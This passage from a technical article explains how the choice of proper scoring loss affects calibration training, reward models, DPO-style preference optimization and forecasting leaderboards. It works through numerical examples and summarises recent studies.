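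They also trained separate classifiers to estimate whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, some with log loss and others with the Brier score. On the same kind of questions as in training, the two losses gave almost identical Brier scores. On other kinds of questions, the order depended on the training data:

| Training questions | Brier score on other questions, log-trained | Brier score on other questions, Brier-trained |
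|---|---|---|
| Combining facts | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Neither loss was consistently better. After training on the fact-combining questions, the classifier trained with Brier loss had a worse Brier score than the one trained with the other loss. When the test questions differ from the training questions, the model that minimizes the training loss is not necessarily the best one for the test.

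In theory, the combined reward does not reduce accuracy at its optimum, but *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found that it can do so in real training runs. Compared with correctness-only training on mathematics problems, the combined reward lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 66.6% to 66.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The theorem assumes that the model can choose the best answer and the right confidence for every question. It does not establish how quickly training will find them, or whether a model of limited size can learn both equally well.

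Lee and Lee's own method also has the model report its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the method penalizes any gap between the model's two confidence figures, and if the answer is wrong, it penalizes confidence in the reasoning. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.5%, 66.1% and 56.7% for the three models, and reduced calibration error on the mathematics problems for all three.

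However, the extra penalties make the reward improper. If both penalties have a strength of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model's expected reward is highest when it states 40% confidence. The method may have improved calibration partly because this incentive to understate confidence offset the overconfidence that remained after training.

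## Reward-model losses and the order they give to responses

To train a language model on human preferences, developers ask people, or another AI model, to compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. They then fit a reward model to these comparisons, which gives any response a single number, and use it to train the language model or to choose among its responses. How the reward model ranks responses matters most for these uses. Two reward models fitted to the same comparisons with different proper losses can rank the same responses in opposite orders.

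### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that someone prefers A is

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Only the gap between the rewards matters. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, 88% of people should prefer A, whether the rewards are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101.

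Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual training loss from this formula by maximum likelihood. For each comparison, the loss is

−log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one).

When the predicted rewards differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 if the person picks the higher-reward response and 2.13 if not. This is log loss for the event "this person prefers A", so it is proper for the probability of preference. Lambert writes that most preference training of language models uses Bradley–Terry models.

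The formula and the loss are separate choices, however. The formula turns a gap into a probability, and log loss then scores that probability. A developer could keep the formula but use the Brier score instead of log loss, which would make the loss (1 − σ(z))² for a gap of z. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call a proper loss combined with such a conversion a proper composite loss. They call the rule that connects probabilities to gaps a link function.

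### DPO and its relatives

The classic method of using a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It trains the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model, which is usually the language model before this training. If the language model could represent any distribution, the best one would multiply the reference model's probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescale the total to one. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the language model:

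reward = β log(new probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The gap between their rewards is then 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14, which predicts that 53% of people would prefer the chosen response.

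Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observe that this recipe doesn't require log loss. They replace it with other functions of the gap that statisticians had long used for classification, and show that several existing methods are special cases. In the table, z is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. The last two columns give the gap with the lowest expected loss when 60% or 90% of people prefer one response to the other.

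| Loss | Formula | Method | Best gap at 60% | Best gap at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Brier score of σ(z) | (1 − σ(z))² | None | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | None | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | IPO | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Squared hinge | (1 − z)² if z < 1, otherwise 0 | None | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Hinge | 1 − z if z < 1, otherwise 0 | SLiC | 1 | 1 |

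A loss can reveal the probability of preference only if different probabilities lead to different best gaps. Let s(z) be the steepness with which the loss falls at a gap of z. If a fraction p of people prefer a response, the expected loss levels off where p s(z) = (1 − p) s(−z), or

p = s(−z) / (s(z) + s(−z)).

The right-hand side must rise with z. It equals σ(z) for log loss and the Brier score, and (1 + z)/2 for squared loss. For the hinge loss it is ½ for every gap between −1 and 1, so the best gap jumps from −1 to 1 as p passes 50%. A reward model fitted with the hinge loss can learn which response most people prefer but not how many prefer it, so the loss is not strictly proper under any conversion. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) includes the squared, squared hinge, logistic and exponential losses among the proper composite losses.

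The squared loss is a borderline case. It is four times the Brier score if a gap of z stands for a probability of (1 + z)/2. This requires gaps between −1 and 1, but a reward model's gaps aren't restricted to that range. A chosen response that leads by 3 gets a loss of 4, the same as one that trails by 1. The squared hinge loss removes the penalty for leads greater than 1.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, rebuild DPO from Savage's theory of proper losses. They replace the Kullback-Leibler penalty with the regret of any proper loss, the Bradley–Terry formula with a more general model of choice that lets people abstain, and the final log loss with another strictly proper loss. They prove that these three parts can be chosen independently and that the final loss need not be convex in the gap. But it must keep falling as the gap grows in the chosen response's favor, which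 rules out IPO's squared loss.

This theorem does not guarantee that minimizing the training loss recovers the probability of preference. A proper loss for a yes/no event has one formula for "yes" and another for "no", and the theorem matches only one of them to the training loss. Training applies that same formula to every winner, which may give the wrong probability if the two formulas are not mirror images. For example, the function 1 − σ(z) satisfies the theorem's conditions, but averaged over comparisons it is the improper linear score. The gap that minimizes it is infinite even if only 51% of people prefer a response.

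### Opposite orders from the same comparisons

Suppose a reward model gives each response a reward of w times its length in hundreds of words. In 90% of comparisons, one response is 100 words longer than the other, and the longer one wins 90% of the time. In the other 10%, one response is 2,000 words longer and wins 20% of the time. The model predicts that the longer response wins with probability σ(w) in the first group and σ(20w) in the second. No w fits both groups, because a 90% win rate requires a positive w and a 20% win rate requires a negative one.

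For log loss, the slope of the expected loss is zero when

0.9(σ(w) − 0.9) + 2(σ(20w) − 0.2) = 0.

The factor of 2 is the 10% share of these comparisons times their gap of 20. At w = −0.024 the two terms are −0.365 and 0.365, so they cancel, and this is the only minimum because log loss is convex in w. The Brier score is lowest at w = 2.2, which fits the common comparisons exactly and the rare ones poorly.

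| | w = −0.024 | w = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted wins for a response 100 words longer (truth: 90%) | 49% | 90% |
| Predicted wins for a response 2,000 words longer (truth: 20%) | 38% | Almost 100% |
| Expected log loss | 0.69 | 3.81 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.249 | 0.161 |
| Comparisons in which the favoured response wins | 17% | 83% |

One reward model scores shorter responses higher and the other scores longer responses higher, so they rank any two responses of different lengths in opposite orders.

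This happens because log loss penalizes confident errors without limit. At w = 2.2, the reward gap for the rare comparisons is 44 in the wrong direction, and their average log loss is 35. Raising w from −0.024 to 2.2 lowers the common comparisons' contribution to the log loss by 0.34 but raises the rare ones' contribution by 3.46. Under the bounded Brier score, the same change lowers the common comparisons' contribution by 0.148 and raises the rare ones' by 0.061.

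People's preferences in this example fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. A short response has a true reward of 0, a medium one that is 100 words longer has 2.2, and a long one that is 2,000 words longer than the short one has −1.4. The right order is therefore medium, short, long. Log loss gives short, medium, long, and the Brier score gives long, medium, short. The Brier score's reward model is better for someone who only chooses between responses of similar length, because it correctly ranks medium above short, but using it to train a language model would produce ever longer responses, which people dislike.

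The sign of w also depends on how often people compare each kind of pair. Log loss gives a positive w if the rare comparisons make up less than 6.25% of the total, and a negative one if they make up more. For the Brier score, the sign changes at about 21%. The two losses therefore order responses oppositely only when the share is between 6.25% and about 21%.

### The role of convexity

It isn't enough in this example to replace log loss with any other proper loss. The exponential loss gives w = −0.013, the squared and squared hinge losses −0.012, and the hinge loss −0.05, so they all favour shorter responses. With a single feature, every convex loss that falls at a gap of zero must agree on the sign. At w = 0, the slope of the expected loss is a negative number times

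0.9 × 1 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0.1 × 20 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.48.

The slope is therefore positive, and a convex curve rising at zero has its minimum to the left of zero. The Brier score of σ(z) avoids this because it is not convex in the gap. It flattens for comparisons that the model gets badly wrong, so those comparisons stop influencing the fit.

Ignoring the rare comparisons would be sensible if they looked different because annotators had clicked the wrong button, and Reid and Williamson prove that no convex proper loss is robust to mislabelled data. But if people really do dislike very long responses, the Brier score discards the most important information in the data.

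Non-convex losses are also harder to minimize. In the example, the Brier score has a local minimum at w = −0.022, separated from the global minimum by a local maximum near w = 0.14. A training run that starts at zero and takes small steps would settle in the local minimum, and its reward model would order responses the same way as log loss. The opposite order occurs at the global minimum, which training may never reach.

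Convex losses can also disagree when the reward model has more freedom. Suppose the model can give any reward to each of three responses, and people compare every pair equally often. B beats A 60% of the time, A beats C 99% of the time, and B beats C 85% of the time. No set of rewards fits all three figures. The results against C imply that A's reward should be well above B's, yet people usually prefer B to A. With C's reward fixed at zero, the best rewards are as follows.

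| Fitting method | Reward of A | Reward of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 2.39 | 2.50 | B |
| Squared loss | 0.82 | 0.86 | B |
| Exponential loss | 1.25 | 1.21 | A |
| Least squares on log-odds | 3.51 | 2.82 | A |

Log loss and squared loss rank the responses by their average share of wins, which is 72.5% for B and 69.5% for A. The exponential loss is another form of the beta family's boosting loss, so it gives more weight to A's near-certain win over C.

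The last row of the table uses a method from *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026). The method estimates the probability that each response beats each of the others, then finds the rewards whose gaps come closest to the log-odds of these probabilities. These rewards are well defined even when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, but they are a different best approximation from the one log loss gives.

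In practice, the choice among these losses has often mattered less than such examples suggest. Tang and colleagues found that their variants reached similar trade-offs between staying close to the reference model and performing well, once they had tuned β for each loss. The losses differ partly in how far they push responses apart, and changing β can partly make up for this. If everyone prefers one response, log loss keeps widening the gap without limit, while the squared and hinge losses stop at a gap of 1.

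### DPO as a projection

The reward in DPO comes from the language model's own probabilities, so DPO can only express rewards that some setting of the language model's parameters produces. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO picks, from these rewards, the ones that minimize

the sum over all pairs of (number of comparisons) × (log-loss regret of the predicted preference).

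Geometrically, this is a projection, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, of the true reward onto the rewards that the language model can express. If the true reward is among them, the projection is the true reward itself. Otherwise, the result depends on how often people compared each pair of responses.

Their example has three responses, with true rewards of 3 (best), 2 (middle) and 1 (worst). The language model has a single parameter, θ, and gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising the middle response's probability relative to the worst one's therefore lowers the best one's probability. The table shows what DPO does with β = 2 and unlimited data when almost all comparisons involve one pair of responses.

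| Pair that people mostly compare | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Middle and worst | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.88 |
| Middle and best | 42% | 25% | 33% | 2.09 |
| Best and worst | 67% | 9% | 24% | 2.42 |

If people mostly compare the second-best of three responses with the worst, they correctly prefer the second-best, and DPO correctly learns how strongly they prefer it. But the training also makes the best response the least likely of the three and lowers the average reward below its starting point. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised it.

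Switching to another proper loss would not help here. When nearly all comparisons are of one pair, every strictly proper loss fits that pair almost exactly and so yields nearly the same θ. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help either.

Gopalan and colleagues propose changing the model instead. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the reward of each training response to account for the part of the true reward that the language model cannot express. A penalty discourages adjustments that would change which language model RLHF would produce. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on general comparisons and tested it on multiple-choice exam questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained it on comparisons built from the same exam, it answered 46.6% correctly after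 DPO, 47.2% after IPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. IPO differs from DPO only in its loss, so in both tests changing the loss helped less than changing the model. With a smaller Llama model tested on a benchmark for reward models, IPO did worse than DPO, improving accuracy over the starting model by 70% compared with 77%.

### Unanimous preferences that a reward model reverses

If everyone prefers one response to another, a reward model should give the preferred response a higher reward. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that reward models can violate it when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the response's features. Their theorem covers any loss that isn't already at its minimum when the two rewards are equal, provided the loss either is strictly convex or is convex and never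 increases as the preferred response's lead grows. These losses include log loss, the exponential loss, the hinge loss and IPO's squared loss.

A simple version of the construction shows why the choice of loss hardly matters. Each response has two features. Three quarters of people like both features equally, and the other quarter dislike the first and don't care about the second. Everyone compares three responses, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks them in that order and the minority ranks them in reverse, so in each pair 75% of people prefer the response with more of the first feature.

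Since all three pairs have the same split, the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, and a linear reward can do that only by ignoring the second feature. Under log loss, the fitted reward is 0.76 times the first feature. Any other strictly convex loss also gives a multiple of the first feature, as does the Brier score of σ(z), where the multiple is 0.82. A slight variation on the last response has features (−0.01, 0.02). The majority prefers the variation because its features add up to more than zero, and the minority prefers it because it has less of the first feature, but the reward model ranks it lower. Ge and colleagues add such a near-copy of each response to keep the comparisons balanced, which barely changes the fitted reward.

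The example also violates a second requirement, pairwise majority consistency. If majority votes on all the pairs form a consistent ranking, and a linear reward can produce it, the reward model should give that ranking. In this example, that ranking is the majority's own.

Ge and colleagues replace loss minimization with a rule that fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response that wins the most majority votes, among those that some linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both requirements, but it assumes that a linear reward can describe each person's preferences.

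In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption. They note a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, though correcting it leaves the theorem unchanged, and then ask how far a reward must depart from linearity to meet the requirements. They allow a separate correction to each response's linear reward and use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that makes the rewards agree with every unanimous and majority preference. If the majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the program drops enough of them to break it.

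The corrections apply only to responses in the data, but a reward model has to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second program that also penalizes the linear part for each preference it gets wrong, and they use only that part afterwards. On a dataset that records each annotator's choices separately, the resulting reward violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss.

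Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) keep the loss and study the reward model and the data in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They apply the theory to principles as well as people, since some developers label comparisons by written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation would then mean that a response that is both less helpful and more harmful gets the higher reward.

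They explain that disagreement limits how large the fitted reward can be. When people disagree about a pair, a large gap in reward increases the loss whichever response it favors, so the reward cannot be large in every direction. Common comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, have the most influence on which directions it is large in. A unanimous preference between two nearly identical responses has hardly any influence.

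Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably limited parameters. A model that could set each response's reward independently would avoid violations, but it could not generalize to new responses. It would avoid them because, with equal numbers of comparisons, log loss would rank responses by their average share of wins, and a unanimously preferred response always has the larger share.

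Changing the comparisons helps. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy prove, under some further assumptions, that minimizing a loss satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often and are all the same size. Majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons are far less uniform, so the result is best read as a reason to balance or reweight preference data. None of these theorems shows how often large reward models reverse a unanimous preference in practice.

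### Comparisons or ratings

Some developers ask people to rate each response separately and fit the reward model to the ratings by squared error. This regression approach differs from Bradley–Terry in both its loss and its target. It estimates each response's average rating, while Bradley–Terry uses log loss to estimate how often people prefer one response to another. Suppose that 60% of people rate response A at 4 out of 4 and the rest rate it at 0, while everyone rates B at 3. A Bradley–Terry model correctly ranks A first because A wins 60% of comparisons, and a regression model correctly ranks B first because B has the higher average rating, 3 against 2.4.

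*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that if a model's scores are close to the true scores in squared error, its Bradley–Terry predictions will also be accurate. This holds if the ratings and the comparisons are based on the same true scores, but in the example they are not.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, made the closest comparison by collecting both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. They trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models and tested how often each gave the better of two responses the higher reward. The table gives these percentages. One of their losses, scaled Bradley–Terry, multiplies the log loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly people preferred the chosen response.

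| Training | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Regression did better overall, but plain Bradley–Terry was best at reasoning, and using one after the other gave the best total score. The labels could explain much of this. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons contain information that the ratings lack. Wang and colleagues also removed comparisons that ended in a tie or on which annotators disagreed widely. A model trained on the remaining comparisons will make preferences look more clear-cut than they are, even if its loss is proper.

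The scaled loss changes the target again. If 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, and slight and strong preferences have weights of 1 and 3, the total weights are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so the fitted probability for A is 33%. B gets the higher reward despite losing most comparisons. A developer may want this, but the reward no longer predicts which response wins most comparisons.

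Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 smaller models on the same data by both methods. Here too the labels differed, because Bradley–Terry used preferences and regression used ratings of several qualities. The regression models also used some preference labels, because the researchers chose the combination of ratings that best predicted people's choices. Their main finding was that replacing the usual Llama model with the best alternative of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, regression and plain Bradley–Terry were only 1.5 points apart.

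*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) keeps the preference labels but changes the prediction task. A classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won, rather than predicting which of two responses wins. On two datasets, these classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models. The comparison is again more between models than between proper losses.

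### When comparisons measure something else

A reward model fitted with a proper loss estimates the probability that one response beats another. The fitted numbers can mislead someone who reads them as probabilities of something else. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a language model that predicts what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube.

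In this setup, a judge sees what actually happened and says which of two described outcomes was closer to it. The Bradley–Terry loss is then applied to the model's own outcome probabilities, so an outcome twice as probable as another should win two thirds of their comparisons. But an outcome that never happens can still win comparisons by being closer to what did happen.

Suppose a cube ends up on the left or the right with equal probability, and never in the middle. "Middle" beats "left" whenever the cube goes right, which is half the time, and beats "right" just as often. "Left" and "right" also each beat the other half the time. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these results perfectly by giving each outcome a probability of one third. Every strictly proper loss would give the same answer, so the Brier score would be no better than log loss.

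Shi and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. Their model distinguished 12 outcomes, and before the comparison training, its estimates of the probability of a hazard, such as dropping the cube, were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. Training on truthful comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated situation. They had calculated in advance that the optimum of the loss would put an average of 38 points on such outcomes, so the error came from the optimum itself rather than from a failure to reach it.

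The comparisons themselves were informative enough. When the researchers replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with the true probability that the judge would prefer each outcome, the same comparisons shifted at most 1.4 points onto outcomes that never occurred. This substitution requires knowing the judge's rule exactly, which is rarely possible with human judges.

How much utility the robot lost depended on how people used the probabilities. Some of the outcomes that gained probability were physically impossible hazards, and including them made the robot reject too many safe pushes. With the safety threshold chosen before the comparison training, it gained 3.2 percentage points less utility per decision than with the corrected formula. Without the impossible outcomes, the average shortfall was below one point. Choosing a new threshold recovered the lost utility, but this required the true outcome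 frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. The experiment covers one task, one small model and one judge, although the optimum that caused the shift does not depend on the model.

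## Leaderboards and the score they use

A leaderboard ranks finished systems, so changing the loss can change their order but not their behavior. Most leaderboards for AI forecasters rank them under one loss. To check whether the order would stay the same under another loss, readers have to score the same forecasts again with that loss.

### Capable models and accelerating growth

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) did this in *Is Capability a Liability?* for 29 language models from seven providers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They measured each model's general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard benchmarks, and correlated capability with forecast quality. A positive correlation means more capable models forecast better.

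Their first test uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building empires. Computer players compete, the researchers freeze the game at some turn, and a language model reads a report on the game so far. Some questions are yes/no, such as whether the Romans will have more money on turn 180 than on turn 60. Others ask for a future amount, and the model answers with five quantiles between 10% and 90%. The researchers scored the yes/no answers with the Brier score and the quantiles with the CRPS.

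The correlation between capability and quality under the CRPS was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest (95% confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02). On the yes/no questions about the same worlds, the correlation was +0.45.

Those are different questions, so the researchers also derived Brier scores from the quantile forecasts for four quantities that often fall during a game: money, territory, population and number of cities. They used the median outcome for each quantity as a threshold and read off the probability that each forecast gave to exceeding it. Across all horizons, the same forecasts produced a correlation of +0.50 under this Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS, so the change of sign comes from the scoring.

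To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until a public-health intervention reverses the trend. The models received 60 days of growth as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation under the CRPS was −0.62. In a control where the numbers grew linearly before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, or +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A drop therefore produces the effect only if the growth before it accelerates.

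Real data gave similar results. The best test uses weekly measles counts from US states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. It is the best because the researchers did not select seasons by their eventual severity. Over 1,339 state-seasons, the correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. The correlation was also negative for COVID-19 cases (−0.54), US house prices before the 2008 crisis (−0.67) and prices during hyperinflations (−0.59), but the researchers chose these cases knowing that the trend had broken.

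Influenza was an exception, with correlations of +0.14 in recent surveillance data and +0.22 in historical epidemics, neither significantly different from zero. Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues had specified the trigger as accelerating growth with a risk of a sudden break. They attribute the influenza result to milder surges, which even in the most explosive historical epidemics were well below those of the worst measles outbreaks. The result fits this explanation but supports it weakly, because the historical test included only seven models.

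### The upper tail

The more capable models raised their 90% quantiles to follow the accelerating growth, while their 10% quantiles hardly moved. When the growth ended, their 90% quantiles were far above the outcome. In the simulated worlds, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90% quantile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest.

Yet by one measure the more capable models had better upper tails. Outcomes should fall below a 90% quantile 90% of the time. In the measles data, sixteen weeks ahead, they did so only 21% of the time for the average model, and more capable models came closer to 90%. Merrill and colleagues write that the raised quantiles worsened scores most in the common, routine seasons, but given the 21% figure, overshooting seems not to have been the usual error. A minority of enormous overshoots probably dominated the averages.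 The average CRPS was around 400 cases for three Mistral models and above 100,000 for several others.

### One threshold or the whole distribution

A Brier score at one threshold is proper, but it evaluates only part of a forecast distribution. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an epidemic will shrink to 100 cases and a 10% chance that it will reach 1,000. A cautious forecaster predicts 100 cases with certainty. A bold one gives 100 cases a 90% chance and 5,000 cases a 10% chance. The table shows each forecaster's regret.

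| Loss | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "more than 500 cases" | 0.01 | 0 |
| CRPS, in cases | 9 | 40 |
| CRPS, on a logarithmic scale (base 10) | 0.010 | 0.007 |

The bold forecaster gives the right probability of exceeding any number of cases from 100 up to 1,000, including 500. All of this forecaster's CRPS regret comes from thresholds between 1,000 and 5,000. The Brier score at 500 is strictly proper for the probability of exceeding 500, but not for the distribution, because a wrong distribution can have zero regret. Merrill and colleagues compared a loss for the whole distribution with a loss for the probability of exceeding 500, so they did not find two strictly proper losses disagreeing about the same target.

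Their measles results have the same pattern as the example. They computed Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes. Sixteen weeks ahead, the correlation with capability was positive at all nine, between +0.28 and +0.55, but it was −0.40 under the CRPS. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the reversal does not depend on the choice of threshold. But the CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores over all thresholds, so the negative correlation most likely comes from thresholds higher than nearly all of the outcomes. The correlation for the Brier score at one of those thresholds might have been negative too, and the researchers recommend checking thresholds in the upper tail.

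The weight given to those thresholds is again a choice. The last row of the table shows the same two forecasts scored on a logarithmic scale, which compresses the high thresholds. This loss is also strictly proper for the distribution, and it ranks the bold forecaster first because overstating a peak fivefold counts for less than missing a tenfold rise. A hospital manager who pays for every empty bed might prefer the ordinary CRPS, while one who mainly fears missing an outbreak might prefer the logarithmic version. Scoring the 29 models under both would show whether the two losses rank them differently, but the study's main results don't include that comparison.

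A leaderboard of yes/no questions at ordinary thresholds can miss a large error that the CRPS would detect. The study does not show that more capable models are worse forecasters under every loss that covers the whole distribution, so the lesson for leaderboards is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

### The energy score

A cleaner comparison comes from research on tabular foundation models, which predict one column of a table from the others after pretraining on many tables. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, use the energy score, a family of losses with a parameter β:

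S(F, y) = E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution F. For β between 0 and 2 the loss is strictly proper, and β = 1 gives the CRPS. A higher β puts more emphasis on large errors. At β = 2 the score becomes the squared error of the forecast's mean, so it no longer judges the rest of the distribution.

Their clearest reversal uses synthetic data. The true values follow sin(x) for x between −3 and 3, with no noise, and five invented forecasters each predict one value with certainty. This makes the second term of the formula zero, so the score is the absolute error raised to the power β. The table gives the forecasters' ranks.

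| Forecaster | β = 0.2 | β = 1.073 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 too high | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact, but 2 too high for x between −0.2 and 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Curve shifted sideways by 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Curve 20% too flat | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Always zero | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The top two forecasters change places at β ≈ 0.9. The losses at β = 0.2 and β = 1.073 are both strictly proper for the same target, so two equally proper losses rank these forecasters in opposite orders, although the forecasters are made up. The second forecaster's fall to fourth place at β = 2 is not an example of this, because that loss is not strictly proper.

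On real datasets, Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned the TabPFN model with several values of β and ranked the resulting versions at each value. The ranking again varied with β. The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every value, while versions trained with a higher β were not reliably the best at the value they were trained with. Turtel and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between training loss and test loss in models that forecast news.

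The same researchers run a public leaderboard for such models. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) reports results on 101 real datasets under many proper losses, and the order of the models depends on the loss. Losses of the same type tend to rank the models similarly. For example, losses that use the forecast's density at the outcome correlate more strongly with each other than with the energy scores.

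However, the differences among the leading models were negligible by the benchmark's measure of effect size, so a small change could reorder them. In September 2026, EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 led under the CRPS with average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73 across the datasets, ahead of a fine-tuned TabPFN at 11.08. But the leading group's advantage over older methods based on decision trees was statistically significant.

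### ForecastBench and the Brier Index

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Merrill, Lee and Karger also work, runs it. It currently scores only yes/no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the institute generates the other half from data series such as share prices.

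Entrants answer different questions, so the board adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026) explains the adjustment for market questions in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data. The board subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, then adds back the market's average score. On 57 market questions from 2024, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding back 0.0769 gives an adjusted score of 0.0596.

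The forecaster cannot influence the subtracted amount, so the adjusted score is still proper. If two forecasters answer the same questions, the adjustment cannot change their order. The adjustment matters when one of them had harder questions. In simulations by the institute, which Dominus summarises, the order under the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score, although both use the same loss.

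In March 2026 the board began to display a new number, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Higher is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50%. The superforecasters' adjusted score of 0.0596 becomes 75.6%.

Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, then corrected this after readers objected. With a single question, the index is the linear score, which is improper because it rewards exaggeration. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as questions are added, and with ten independent questions the forecast with the best expected score is close to the honest one.

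The board averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the index ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores. Taking the root for each question before averaging could change that order. Suppose one forecaster misses by 0.1 and 0.5 on two questions, and another misses by 0.34 on both. The second has the better average Brier score, 0.116 against 0.130, and the better index, 66% against 64%. If the board took the root first, the first forecaster would lead by 70% to 66%.

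The new index keeps the same ranking but changes the gaps between scores. The institute had fitted a straight line to the progress of the best language models and projected that they would match superforecasters in March 2027. The same method applied to the new index gave May 2027, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

In July 2026, before either date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values for a difference were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. By 11 August, its index on those questions was 76.6%, compared with 75.6% for the superforecasters.

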